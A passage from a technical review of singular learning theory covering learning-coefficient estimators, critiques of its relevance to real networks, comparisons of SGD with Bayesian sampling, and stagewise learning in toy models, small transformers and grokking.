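In all but the smallest Pythia models, λ-hat rose smoothly with the number of training steps. Kumar and colleagues had already found that models become harder to round as they train on more data. Two quantities that both rise steadily over time will correlate strongly even if neither affects the other. For example, at 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000 steps, a straight line relates the logarithm of the number of steps to its square root with an R² of 0.94, or 0.98 without the first two points.

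Urdshals and colleagues also plotted the required grid against training steps, and the curves looked similar to those for λ-hat. They say this is expected because λ-hat rises with training. But it also means that the number of steps predicts compressibility about as well as λ-hat does, without needing to be computed. The models with 14 to 70 million weights are potentially more informative because their λ-hat doesn't rise smoothly, but they are also the models for which the researchers had to leave out copies at step 90,000.

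A better test would train several copies of a model for the same number of steps, but with different learning rates or batch sizes, and check whether the copies with a lower λ-hat tolerate coarser rounding. Changing these settings changed λ-hat in the image classifiers. Comparing Pythia models of different sizes at the same step cannot settle the question, because the sampler's step size differed between them. The existing experiment shows that λ-hat is consistent with compressibility over much of training. This is useful evidence that the estimates aren't just noise, but it doesn't show that degeneracy makes the models compressible.

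### Cheaper and rival estimators

Several proposals from 2026 try to fix weaknesses of the SGLD estimator. One weakness is that it depends on the loss at w*, which is the wrong baseline if training hasn't reached a minimum. The gamma distribution has variance λ/(nβ)², so one can instead estimate λ by multiplying the variance of the sampled losses by (nβ)². This method doesn't need a baseline, because shifting all the losses by the same amount doesn't change their variance. Toru Imai proved in 2019 that it works under the usual assumptions of singular learning theory.

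Small batches inflate the variance, because the loss varies from batch to batch even when the weights stay the same. In *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, Cai (2026) measures the loss on several batches at each weight setting and subtracts the variance caused by batch differences. In small networks trained on handwritten digits, this batch noise made up 77.5% of the raw variance after 40 passes through the data. The corrected variance reached a low point in the middle of training and then rose in all five networks, while the raw variance kept falling.

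It is unclear whether this turning point reflects a change in λ. If the loss is linear, the usual estimator gives a negative value and the variance method gives a positive one of the same size. Both values depend on how far the pull lets the weights move. Cai therefore treats the result as a measure of the loss landscape at a chosen scale, and as an estimate of λ only under further conditions.

Another weakness is the amount of computation LLC estimates need. Shirodkar and Narayanan used 4,400 forward and backward passes through the network for each estimate, and they cite recommendations of 10,000 to a million. Their alternative is to look for "dead directions", along which moving the weights has no first-order effect on the output. These directions appear as very small singular values or eigenvalues in a layer's activations or gradients. The version that needs the least computation uses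 a single forward pass and a standard matrix calculation.

These measures ranked the 14 linear networks with known λ almost perfectly. Multiplying the number of hidden neurons by the rank of the target did so too, without any measurement, and Shirodkar and Narayanan rightly treat the ranking as only a minimum requirement. In a harder test, they built linear networks with one to four dead directions. With two, three and four dead directions, one of their measures changed 2.0, 3.1 and 4.0 times as fast as with one, so its rate of change can be used to count them.

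They also trained small transformers of four different widths on modular addition, which is addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. Their measures clearly separated the widths, while λ-hat stayed about the same, even with nine times as much sampling. λ-hat may still be accurate, because nobody knows the true λ of these transformers, and a wider network that has learned the same rule may have the same λ. In the deep linear networks with λ = 200, extra width didn't change the true value.

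Dead directions differ in how flat they are, which a count of them doesn't capture. If the loss rises like t^(2k) at a distance t along a direction, that direction contributes 1/(2k) to λ. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) estimates k for each direction separately. In a transformer block with a known k of 2, the method gave 1.95. Searching along individual weights gave 1.26, because the dead direction was a combination of several weights.

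Exact results could test all these estimators more strictly. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that computes the LLC of any polynomial loss in two weights in a limited number of steps. *Symmetries and Singularities* (2026) derives exact local values at solutions where the unused columns of two weight matrices are zero, and proposes running the SGLD estimator at those solutions. Unlike Aoyagi's formula, both results give the local coefficient at a specific solution, which is what the estimator is supposed to measure.

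## Whether the theory describes real networks, 2020 to 2026

The learning coefficient λ describes the limit of infinitely many examples, but every estimate λ-hat comes from finite data. Critics of singular learning theory doubt that real networks come close to this limit. They also doubt that the theory explains why networks generalise, or that results about Bayesian learning apply to gradient descent.

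### A network that learns zero

In *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, an essay that was online by June 2026, the mathematician Dmitry Vaintrob picked an example that should suit the theory. The network has one input, 128 neurons and 256 weights:

f(x) = a₁·tanh(b₁x) + … + a₁₂₈·tanh(b₁₂₈x).

The inputs are normally distributed and the target is y = 0. The network is a wider version of the two-neuron network with λ = 2/3, so it has an exact singularity. Vaintrob took its λ to be 64. If all 128 output weights are zero, the output is zero whatever the input weights are, and keeping each of those 128 weights close to zero adds ½ to λ.

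He then asked how much data it takes to see this value. One can write the network's output as a weighted sum of Hermite polynomials (1, x, x² − 1, x³ − 3x and so on), which are uncorrelated when x is normally distributed. Vaintrob calls them modes. After rescaling each mode to a mean square of 1, the excess loss is proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients. Only odd degrees appear, because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x). The coefficients also shrink very fast because tanh is so smooth. With input weights between −1 and 1, the squared coefficient of degree k falls roughly like

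e^(−π√k).

With n examples, the posterior hardly responds to differences in loss below 1/n. The mode of degree k therefore matters only once n exceeds about e^(π√k), and each mode that matters adds at most about ½ to λ-hat. Leaving out constant factors, this gives a ceiling on λ-hat:

| Examples | Highest odd degree that matters | Number of odd modes | Ceiling on λ-hat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
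| 1 million | 19 | 10 | 5 |
| 1 billion | 43 | 22 | 11 |
| 1 trillion | 77 | 39 | 19.5 |
| 10²² | 259 | 130 | 65 |

By this count, λ-hat cannot reach 64 with fewer than about 10²² examples. With any realistic amount of data, learning to return roughly zero is far easier than a coefficient of 64 implies.

Vaintrob also conjectured that λ-hat stays roughly proportional to the ceiling and so grows like (ln n)². λ-hat would then quadruple between a thousand and a million examples, and the free energy would grow like (ln n)³ instead of ln n. He tested this by sampling weights at different values of n, and his estimates of λ-hat lay roughly on a straight line when plotted against (ln n)². He warns that sampling is finicky when n is large and that the measurement may be flawed. The experiment also didn't reach the plateau that the theory predicts, so he could only extrapolate to it.

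### The correct coefficient

Benjamin Gerraty, a PhD candidate at the University of Melbourne, pointed out in the comments that the true λ is far below 64, and Watanabe emailed Vaintrob to say the same. Watanabe had published an upper bound in 2001, and he and Aoyagi found the exact value in 2005. Watanabe (2026), in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*, restates it for H neurons:

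λ = (H + r² + r) / (4r + 2),

where r is √H rounded down. Two neurons give 2/3, as before. For 128 neurons, r is 11 and λ is 260/46, or about 5.65. Watanabe's inputs are uniformly distributed instead of normally, but this doesn't change the coefficient.

*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) gives a rule that produces the same number. The series for tanh contains the powers x, x³, x⁵ and so on. The rule adds their exponents, starting with the smallest, until the sum reaches the number of input weights, here 128, and counts how many exponents that takes. The first eleven add up to 121, and the remaining 7 is 7/23 of the twelfth. The count is therefore 11.3, and λ is half of this. λ is so low because the output weights don't all have to be near zero. The input weights can all be slightly smaller instead, which shrinks the high powers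 most.

Vaintrob conceded that he had misremembered the coefficient but maintained that the fundamental issue was unchanged. The correction matters more than that for his own example, where λ is 5.65. The ceiling passes this value at about three million examples, after which it no longer shows that λ-hat must be below λ. The argument works better for wider networks, because λ grows like half the square root of the width. The ceiling reaches λ at about 70 billion examples for 1,000 neurons, where λ is 15.8, and at about 2 × 10¹⁹ examples for 10,000 neurons, where λ is 50. The omitted constants could shift these figures by several orders of magnitude, but the required data still grow faster than any fixed power of the width.

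Gerraty also disputed how general the problem is. In a linear network with one input and one output,

f(x) = (a₁b₁ + … + a_H·b_H)·x,

only one item is for sale, so λ is ½ at any width, and the data needed to reach the limit don't have to grow with the width. He cites *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) for linear networks followed by a softmax, which turns outputs into probabilities, and for ReLU networks whose λ is also independent of width under certain conditions. Vaintrob agreed about linear networks, and his essay had already set polynomial activations aside. The ReLU case limits him more, since many practical networks use ReLUs. His argument is strongest for wide networks with smooth, non-polynomial activations.

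The figure of 64 is the coefficient for the same network when the input weights stay fixed at random values and only the output weights are trained. This makes the model regular, with an expected excess loss of about 64/n. Watanabe's 2026 paper compares this with training both sets of weights, which doubles the number of adjustable weights but lowers the expected excess loss to 5.65/n. With 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 neurons, this loss is 500,000/n when the input weights are fixed and at most about 13,737/n when both sets are trained. Watanabe concludes that singularities still matter in wide networks.

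His theorem assumes that n is much larger than the width, without specifying how much larger. One step of the proof gives an idea. With fixed input weights and one output, the excess loss is approximately

(1/2n) · Σ nν / (nν + 1),

where the sum runs over the eigenvalues ν of the matrix of average products between the neurons' outputs. An eigenvalue adds its full share only if it is much larger than 1/n. The 128 curves tanh(bx) look so alike that most of these eigenvalues are minute, so even the regular model needs an astronomical amount of data to reach 64/n. Vaintrob's effect is therefore real, but it comes from the many directions that are almost flat, and it doesn't require a singularity.

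### What λ-hat measures with finite data

Vaintrob accepts λ-hat as a guide to how well a Bayesian learner performs with a given amount of data, but he rejects the view that it measures a property of an exact singularity.

A loss in one weight shows the difference:

K = w⁴ + 0.000001·w².

The w² term dominates very close to zero, so λ is exactly ½, but this happens only once the excess loss falls to around 10⁻¹². At a million examples the w⁴ term dominates and λ-hat is about ¼. For predicting the error at that sample size, ¼ is more accurate than the true value of ½.

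In an earlier essay, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob argued that real networks are usually in this position. Except for singularities due to built-in symmetries, exact singularities disappear when there is even a tiny mismatch between the target and what the network can express. One of his examples is approximating a trained weight matrix by a product of two thinner ones. The λ of this problem depends on how many of the matrix's singular values, the strengths of its independent components, are exactly zero. In real networks, most singular values follow a power law, with the ith proportional to i^(−0.3) or i^(−0.5). At an exponent of −0.4, the thousandth singular value is still 6% of the first, and no clear gap separates the large values from those that could be treated as zero. Vaintrob reports that treating the small values as zero gets even the growth rate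 of the free energy wrong, but he leaves out the calculation.

Another example is modular addition, for which he cites an analysis using mean-field theory, a method from physics that replaces the interactions among many neurons with their average effect. In that analysis, each neuron contributes, to a first approximation, a fixed amount to the complexity. That amount is irrational, whereas a learning coefficient is always a rational number.

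Defenders of the theory reply that asymptotic formulas often work long before the limit, and that only experiments can show where they fail. Lau and colleagues' accurate estimates of λ for deep linear networks support this reply. But Vaintrob already expects the theory to hold in two settings, highly symmetric linear models and models with around 20 weights. Nobody knows the true λ for large nonlinear networks, so estimates for those networks can't be checked against it.

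### Simple for the network, simple for people

A different criticism would stand even if λ described real networks perfectly. Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, points out that classical theory already guarantees good results for any well-behaved learner with unlimited data. The puzzle is why networks do well with limited data, and the answer depends on whether the functions they favour resemble the rules behind real tasks. Singular learning theory shows that a Bayesian learner favours functions with a low λ, but it only assumes that these functions resemble those rules.

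Skalse's counterexample is a learner with 15 weights that outputs polynomials of up to fourth degree. It has more weights than it needs and meets the theorems' assumptions. But one can design such a learner so that a contrived polynomial has a lower λ than an obvious one, and it will then prefer the contrived one when both fit the data. Lau and colleagues' model with a built-in lookup table has the same defect.

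In the discussion below the essay, Murfet accepted that such learners exist. He replied that λ is meant to measure how much information it takes to refine a nearly correct setting of a given network's weights, not how simple a function is in itself. He then split the puzzle into two questions. The first is how a model with far too many weights can generalise at all, when BIC would rule it out. Murfet thinks the theory comes close to answering this, apart from open problems about finite data, gradient descent and the condition on the squared excess loss. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise on natural data, and he agreed that the theory has no answer. Its only results specific to neural networks concerned the coefficients of tanh networks, shallow ReLU networks and deep linear networks.

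Murfet did claim that the theory makes partial progress by turning the unanswered question into that of why natural datasets lead to a low λ and a low singular fluctuation. He also granted that some introductions to the theory had led readers to think the matter was settled. He sees the theory's main value in the study of abrupt changes during learning, such as those in the toy model of superposition, a small network that has to store more features than it has neurons.

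Skalse was also less puzzled than Murfet about how such models can generalise at all. An ideal Bayesian reasoner gives some prior probability to every computable hypothesis, so having very many hypotheses is not a flaw. He believes that a low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in actual neural networks, but this is an extra assumption that doesn't follow from the theorems.

Skalse is right on the logic, because a theorem that holds for every singular model can't explain what distinguishes neural networks, just as universal approximation couldn't. He suggests studying the parameter-function map directly, as Valle Pérez and colleagues did by drawing weights at random. That approach also depends on an unproved assumption about the world, that real tasks tend to have simple solutions.

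### Why gradient descent might differ

All of this concerns Bayesian learning. Kaarel Hänni has argued in online discussions that conditioning a random network on the training data is a completely different algorithm from gradient descent, because gradient descent is local. It can't reach a solution with a large volume if no downhill path leads there, and full parity is the extreme case of this. Hänni suspects that even samplers such as SGLD, run for any feasible time on a large network, would move to a nearby solution and stay there, which would make them more like SGD than like a true Bayesian learner.

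He also argues that, because the two algorithms differ so much, the success of trained networks is weak evidence that Bayesian ones would generalise well. He considers infinitely wide networks that learn yes-or-no functions from a standard distribution of starting weights. By a calculation he calls loose, the Bayesian learner then reduces to regression on a fixed list of parities. It can't build intermediate results the way trained networks do when they learn a staircase function.

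According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), SGD would act like a Langevin sampler if its gradient noise had the same strength in every direction and never changed. Networks that fit all their training examples violate this condition. Under squared error, every example's gradient is then zero, so the noise disappears and SGD stops, while a sampler keeps moving. The two algorithms could still tend to reach the same functions, and researchers have tested whether they do.

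### Comparing trained networks with random ones

Mingard, Skalse and two colleagues ran the largest comparison in 2020. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLUs to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. They did this about a million times from different random weights, each time until the network fitted all 10,000 training images. After each run they recorded its answers on 100 new images, and they treated each of the 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible patterns of answers as one function. For the Bayesian side, they drew a million patterns from a Gaussian process, which approximates the posterior of a very wide network.

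The average error on the new images was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Bayesian samples. The same few dozen patterns accounted for 90% of the results of each method. 913 patterns appeared in both samples, covering 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian draws. Results were similar for other optimisers, for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing and for a recurrent network on film reviews.

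Part of this agreement may be easy to get, because with fewer than two errors per hundred images, a pattern is little more than a list of the images the network got wrong. Any two good classifiers probably misclassify the same ambiguous digits, and Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different images were roughly independent. But this doesn't seem to explain all of the agreement, since similar accuracy doesn't guarantee similar functions. They also sampled from the neural tangent kernel, an approximation to gradient descent in infinitely wide networks. Its average error was 1.69%, between the averages of the other two methods, yet the patterns it found covered only 65.8% of the SGD runs.

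The Gaussian process is a weaker point, because it only approximates random networks of finite width. Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues used actual random networks, with a method they call Guess and Check. It draws all the weights at random and keeps the network only if it classifies every training example correctly. They argued that the networks they kept generalised about as well as those trained by SGD. This supports the volume hypothesis, which holds that among the weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up far more volume than those that generalise badly. Any method that reaches a low training loss would then probably find weights that generalise well.

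Guess and Check works only on tiny problems. If a random network were equally likely to give any set of answers, it would fit 20 yes-or-no labels about once in a million draws, and 10,000 labels practically never. The bias towards simple functions improves the odds, but not enough for ordinary datasets.

Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein repeated the comparison in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) and found that Chiang and colleagues had put SGD at a disadvantage by choosing its starting weights poorly. With better starting weights, widening the network improved SGD's accuracy on new examples but made little difference to the accuracy of randomly sampled networks. Peleg and Hein attribute SGD's advantage to larger margins, meaning its outputs lie further from the threshold between yes and no. Extra depth hurt both methods about equally, so they attribute that effect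 to the architecture.

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves a sharper result for matrix factorisation, in which a product of matrices is used to fill in unseen information about a table. Random sampling generalises worse as the matrices get wider, eventually doing worse than gradient descent, but it generalises better with depth, the number of matrices in the product. Peleg and Hein observed the opposite effect of depth in classifiers, so neither finding is likely to hold for all networks.

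*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) compares SGD with random sampling on three architectures and two datasets. SGD generalised better when there were few training examples, but its advantage generally shrank as the number of examples grew. The paper also describes work by Yang and colleagues (2026), who estimated what share of the low-loss weight space reaches each level of performance on new data. In many of their models, most of that space consisted of networks that did at least as well as those trained with carefully tuned SGD, though in one case the effect disappeared once the network was wide enough.

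*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) offers a reason why more data would help. Each dataset has its own loss landscape, and with few examples the largest regions may belong to solutions that fit those examples but fail on new ones. It also cites earlier experiments in which researchers "poisoned" the data with wrongly labelled examples so that training ended in solutions that generalise badly. These solutions occupied much smaller volumes than ordinary ones.

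Even a perfect match between SGD and random sampling would support only the claim that volume matters, not the claim that singularities create the volume. The match also seems to get worse with width and better with data, and large language models are very wide and trained on a great deal of data. Nobody knows which effect is stronger at that scale, because it isn't feasible to draw random networks of that size until one fits the training data.

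## Which structures form, and in what order, 2022 to 2026

If loss and λ trade off in training as they do in Watanabe's free energy, a network should begin with simple solutions that have a high loss and move to complex ones with a lower loss. It should also abandon a structure it has learned when another strikes a better balance between loss and λ. The theorems apply only to Bayesian learning, but since 2022 researchers have looked for the same order in gradient training.

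Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) make a similar prediction from description length in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. As the amount of data grows, a learner should move from a simple shortcut to a complex feature only when the feature saves more bits on the data than it adds to the model. On a partly synthetic benchmark, networks went through the same sequence of solutions as an optimal two-part code.

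### Polygons in the toy model of superposition

Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the toy model of superposition in 2022. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied a version with six features and two hidden neurons. Only one feature is on at a time, with a strength μ between 0 and 1. The network compresses the six inputs into two numbers and then has to reproduce the input from them:

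f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Each feature i has a column Wᵢ of W, which is an arrow in the plane. When feature i is on with value μ, output j is ReLU(μ·Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bⱼ). If the biases are zero, two arrows at right angles or wider don't interfere, because their dot product is zero or negative and the ReLU outputs zero. Four arrows of length 1, spaced at right angles, therefore store four of the six features perfectly and lose the other two. Each lost feature adds 1/18 to the loss, since it is on one time in six and the mean of μ² is 1/3. The total loss for this square arrangement is 0.111.

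A pentagon stores five of the six features with some interference. Its arrows have length 1.17 and its biases are −0.28, so a feature at full strength gives 1.09 at its own output and 0.14 at each neighbour's. A hexagon stores all six, with more interference.

| Arrangement | Features stored | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 5 | 7 | 0.0687 |
| Pentagon with a constant guess for the sixth feature | 5 | 8.5 | 0.0618 |
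| Hexagon | 6 | 8.5 | 0.0482 |

The values of λ for the pentagon and hexagon come from counting the directions that matter. The network has 18 weights and biases, and rotating the whole figure changes nothing, so 17 directions matter for the hexagon and λ is 17/2. In the pentagon, the sixth arrow and its bias can also vary freely as long as the arrow is short and the bias negative, which removes three more directions. The constant guess is 1/12, the average value of the missing feature, and it lowers the loss by 1/144.

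Chen and colleagues proved that these arrangements are critical points, where every slope of the loss is zero. They then sampled the posterior for datasets of different sizes. The free energy formula predicts a switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 examples, and in their samples it happened between 600 and 700. The formula therefore worked with only hundreds of examples, far from the limit of infinite data, at least for a network of 18 weights. Below 400 examples, they could not classify the samples reliably.

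Chen and colleagues ran SGD on 1,000 examples, starting near squares with a high loss, which made it easier to see several transitions in one run. The loss stayed level near one arrangement, then dropped suddenly as the weights moved to another, and λ-hat rose with each drop. In one sequence, the weights moved from a square to the pentagon and then to the pentagon with the constant guess. The researchers did not see the pentagon turn into the hexagon, the main transition in the posterior, in any run.

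The trade-off between loss and λ can't explain why SGD stops at a pentagon. The pentagon with the constant guess has the same λ as the hexagon and a 28% higher loss, so with enough data a Bayesian posterior would put almost no weight on it. Chen and colleagues suggest that the two regions may be far apart or separated by high loss, or that SGD rarely moves from one to the other. The plain pentagon also has a local obstacle: small changes to the sixth arrow and its bias leave the loss unchanged, so SGD has no gradient to move them.

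Chen and colleagues therefore propose the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis that every transition in gradient training has a counterpart in the posterior, though the posterior may have transitions that training never makes. Their analysis supported this for most of the transitions they saw and was inconclusive for two. Some estimates of λ were negative at the most degenerate points, so only the order of the estimates is meaningful there.

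### Stages in small transformers

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar progression in a language model with about 3 million weights. The model has two attention layers and none of the ordinary neuron layers found in most transformers. They estimated the LLC throughout training and divided training into stages at the points where the LLC curve levelled off. Then they looked for changes in the model within each stage.

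| Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learns which token usually follows the current one (bigrams) |
| 900–6,500 | It starts to use word order and learns common sequences of three and four tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | Some first-layer heads begin to attend to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form in the second layer |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

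An induction head continues a sequence that has occurred earlier in the text. If "Ada Lovelace" appears once and "Ada" appears again, the head predicts "Lovelace". A head in the first layer marks each position with the token before it, so the position of "Lovelace" is marked "Ada". A head in the second layer then finds a position whose mark matches the current token and copies the token there. Once this circuit forms, the model predicts better late in a text than early because it can use what came before, an ability called in-context learning.

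The order broadly fits the prediction. Bigrams need only the current token, common sequences need a few tokens and their order, and induction needs two heads that work together. But the induction circuit formed in stages. Between steps 900 and 6,500, the heads that would later form it began to exchange information, before the model's outputs or attention patterns measurably changed.

A second transformer, with about 50,000 weights, learned to solve regression problems from examples in its input. Each input contained pairs (x, y) that followed a hidden linear rule, and the network had to predict the next y. Over the first 1,000 steps it learned to answer roughly zero, the best guess that ignores the pairs. By step 40,000 it had learned to use the pairs. From then until step 320,000 it got better on typical inputs but worse on unusually large ones, while many weights in its final normalisation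 layer shrank to zero.

λ-hat fell during those later steps, and in the language model it fell while the previous-token heads formed. Hoogland and colleagues point out that no current theory accounts for these falls. In the regression model, the shrinking weights may explain part of the fall, because the output hardly depends any more on many other weights.

Hoogland and colleagues set the stage boundaries using the LLC alone, which gives some protection against choosing them to fit a story. Other random seeds gave similar stages. In the regression model, Hessian statistics didn't show clear boundaries. But so much changes early in training that a search with many measures would probably find some change in almost any interval. Hoogland and colleagues say that a causal connection between degeneracy and structure has not yet been established, and the title of the journal version has "and"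 where this one has "drives".

Later work tested the roles of attention heads by intervening on them. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) follows heads that copy a repeated name and heads that suppress it in two language models, each with 160 million weights. Swapping names in the input showed that the copying heads already pushed the model towards wrong answers at the earliest checkpoint examined, before the suppressing heads took effect. In one of the models, these copying heads later became useful. A structure can stay in place while its role changes, and a single complexity measure for the whole network wouldn't reveal that change.

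### A general solution that gives way

In-context regression also provides the clearest example of a network losing a structure it had learned. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with 2.65 million weights on inputs of up to 16 (x, y) pairs. Each x has eight components, and the hidden rule comes from a fixed list of M rules.

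The network can use either of two methods. Ridge regression fits a linear rule to the pairs, shrinking its coefficients slightly towards zero, and works for any rule. The list method, which Carroll and colleagues call dMMSE, averages the M rules, weighting each by how well it fits the pairs so far. This is the best possible method for the training distribution, but it requires the network to memorise the list and can fail on other rules.

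Suppose each x is a single number and the list contains only the slopes 1 and 3. The noise has variance 0.125, as in the experiment, and the network has seen one pair:

| True slope | Pair seen | Ridge estimate | List estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, on the list | x = 1, y = 2.9 | 2.58 | 3.00 |
| 2, not on the list | x = 1, y = 2.2 | 1.96 | 2.92 |

The size of the list determined what the transformers did:

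| Rules on the list | Course of training |
|---|---|
| Very few | Straight to the list method |
| 16 to 128 | Towards ridge first, then to the list method |
| 182 and 256 | Ends between the two |
| 362 or more | To ridge, and stays there |

For the middle group, the error on new rules fell and then rose again, as Madhur Panwar and colleagues had observed earlier. Carroll and colleagues explain this as a changing tradeoff between loss and complexity. A longer list makes the list method more complex and its advantage over ridge smaller. Ridge is therefore favored early on, until the list method's lower loss outweighs its complexity and it replaces ridge.

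Their measurements mostly agree. λ-hat for the list method rose with M and passed the value for ridge at about the list size where ridge began to appear as a temporary stage. But they measured the value for ridge in models that had settled on it after training on long lists, not in models passing through the temporary stage. λ-hat for the list method also stopped rising once the list exceeded 32 rules, although a list of 128 contains four times as many rules to remember. Carroll and colleagues suspect that the transformers only approximate the list method.

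The result for long lists doesn't fit the Bayesian account. The list method has the lower loss for every finite M, so the posterior must favour it given enough data. Yet the transformers with 362 or more rules never switched from ridge to the list method. Carroll and colleagues leave open whether these transformers lacked capacity or training time, or whether gradient descent follows a different principle.

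Training replaces the general solution here because memorising the list gives a lower loss on the training distribution. A solution with a low λ therefore may not last, and the one that replaces it can be worse on new tasks.

### Grokking on modular addition

In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns a general rule that lets it answer new ones. Alethea Power and colleagues reported this in 2022 in small networks trained on modular addition. The inputs are two numbers a and b below a prime p, and the answer is the remainder of a + b after division by p.

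Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one such transformer computes. It treats addition as rotation, as on a clock. Nine hours are a turn of 270° and five hours a turn of 150°, and together they make 420°, which is the same as 60°, or two o'clock. The network represents a and b by sines and cosines and combines them with trigonometric identities such as

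cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y.

It can then score every possible answer c by

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

where the frequency k is a whole number. The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other. With p = 113, however, the closest wrong answer scores 0.998. Adding up several frequencies widens the gap, because an answer that is nearly right at one frequency is usually further off at another. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), Nanda and colleagues found between three and eight frequencies, while later work showed that different training settings can lead to a different mechanism. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports grokking and a trigonometric solution in an image generator too.

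The general solution forms gradually. Nanda and colleagues divide training into memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup, when the memorised answers fade. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that accuracy on new examples jumps during cleanup because the general mechanism is already there, but the memorised answers outweigh it until then. In sparse parity too, the network makes progress long before its accuracy jumps.

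*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes the cleanup to weight decay. A network that already answers every training example correctly can still lower its loss by making its outputs larger and so more confident. Larger outputs usually require larger weights, which weight decay penalises. Varma and colleagues call a mechanism efficient if it produces large outputs from small weights. If the general mechanism is more efficient than the memorising one, gradient descent can lower the total loss by strengthening the first and weakening the second.

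The delay also requires the general mechanism to be slower to learn. Varma and colleagues checked this in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables whose strengths could change. Accuracy on new examples improved late if the general table was more efficient and slower to learn. There was no delay if both tables were learned equally fast, and the general table never took over if it was less efficient.

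They also predicted how the amount of data would affect the outcome. A memorising mechanism needs larger weights as examples are added, whereas the general one does not, so the two are equally efficient at some critical dataset size. When a network that had already grokked was trained further on much less data than this, it returned to memorisation. Near the critical size, another network improved late but reached only 83% accuracy on new examples. Because these experiments changed the amount of data and produced the predicted effects, they are stronger evidence than a correlation between two curves.

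Efficiency and λ are different quantities. A penalty on squared weights corresponds to a normal prior centred on zero, and the prior affects the free energy only through terms that stay bounded as n grows. Carroll and colleagues note that the usual trade of higher λ for lower loss can't explain grokking, in which complexity falls, although the bounded terms might. When two solutions have the same loss, the one with lower λ has the lower leading terms in its free energy at every sample size, so these terms don't predict that memorisation comes first.

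In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) separate which solution the posterior prefers from when SGD reaches it. They trained networks with 1,024 hidden neurons and a squaring activation on addition modulo 53, using 100 random seeds. They estimated λ-hat, which is lower for more degenerate solutions, from training data alone. It rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on new examples increased. The sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, a measure of sharpness, also peaked and fell, but it began to rise again after accuracy had levelled off, while λ-hat kept falling.

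Cullen and colleagues also derived formulas for λ, but these don't show that the general solution is simpler, so the claim that complexity falls depends on the measurements. With p = 53 and K = 1,024 neurons, the upper bound for memorisation is pK/2 = 27,136, while the value for a typical general solution is K(3p − 1)/2 = 80,896. The memorisation formula treats the first layer as frozen, so the two numbers cover different sets of weights. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the actual general solution may not be typical and may have a lower λ. The formula for the general solution gives a value below the memorisation bound if 343 or fewer neurons are effectively distinct.

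Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested whether free energy can predict the length of the grokking delay. He trained 500 networks on 40% of the 2,809 possible sums modulo 53, and 168 of them grokked. He based his hypothesis on the Arrhenius law in chemistry, in which the rate of a reaction depends exponentially on its activation energy. The logarithm of the delay decreased with the change in free energy, as he predicted, but the correlation was weak. A repeat with 60 toy models of superposition was inconclusive because the sign of the slope depended on the method used to detect transitions.

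The weak correlation may be poor evidence about free energy, because the Arrhenius law depends on the height of the barrier between two states, which the difference between the start and end states doesn't determine. Lakkapragada lists measuring the barrier as future work. His estimates of λ may also be off, since they came out too low for ordinary polynomials, where every coefficient matters and the exact λ is known. When x is restricted to a short interval, high powers of x look almost alike, which creates the nearly flat directions that Vaintrob described. This explains the low estimates better than Lakkapragada's suggestion that the restriction makes different polynomials coincide, because two polynomials that agree on an interval have the same coefficients.

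### From saddle to saddle

Gradient descent can also learn simple things before complex ones even if volume plays no role. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) separates research on simplicity in the parameter-function map from research on the dynamics of learning. In the dynamical explanation, training starts from small weights and moves from one saddle point to the next. The loss hardly changes near a saddle, then drops as the network learns something new and escapes.

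A small linear network shows how this works. It has two separate parts, a₁b₁x₁ and a₂b₂x₂, and has to learn a slope of 1 for the first and 0.1 for the second. For each part the loss is ½(s − ab)², where s is the target slope. If a and b start out equal, their product u changes at the rate

2u(s − u).

While u is small, it grows exponentially, and it grows faster when s is larger. If all weights start at 0.01, the first part reaches half its target slope after 4.6 units of time and the second after 34.5. With a step size of 0.01, that takes 460 and about 3,450 steps. The loss curve therefore has two plateaus and two drops, and the network learns the stronger signal first.

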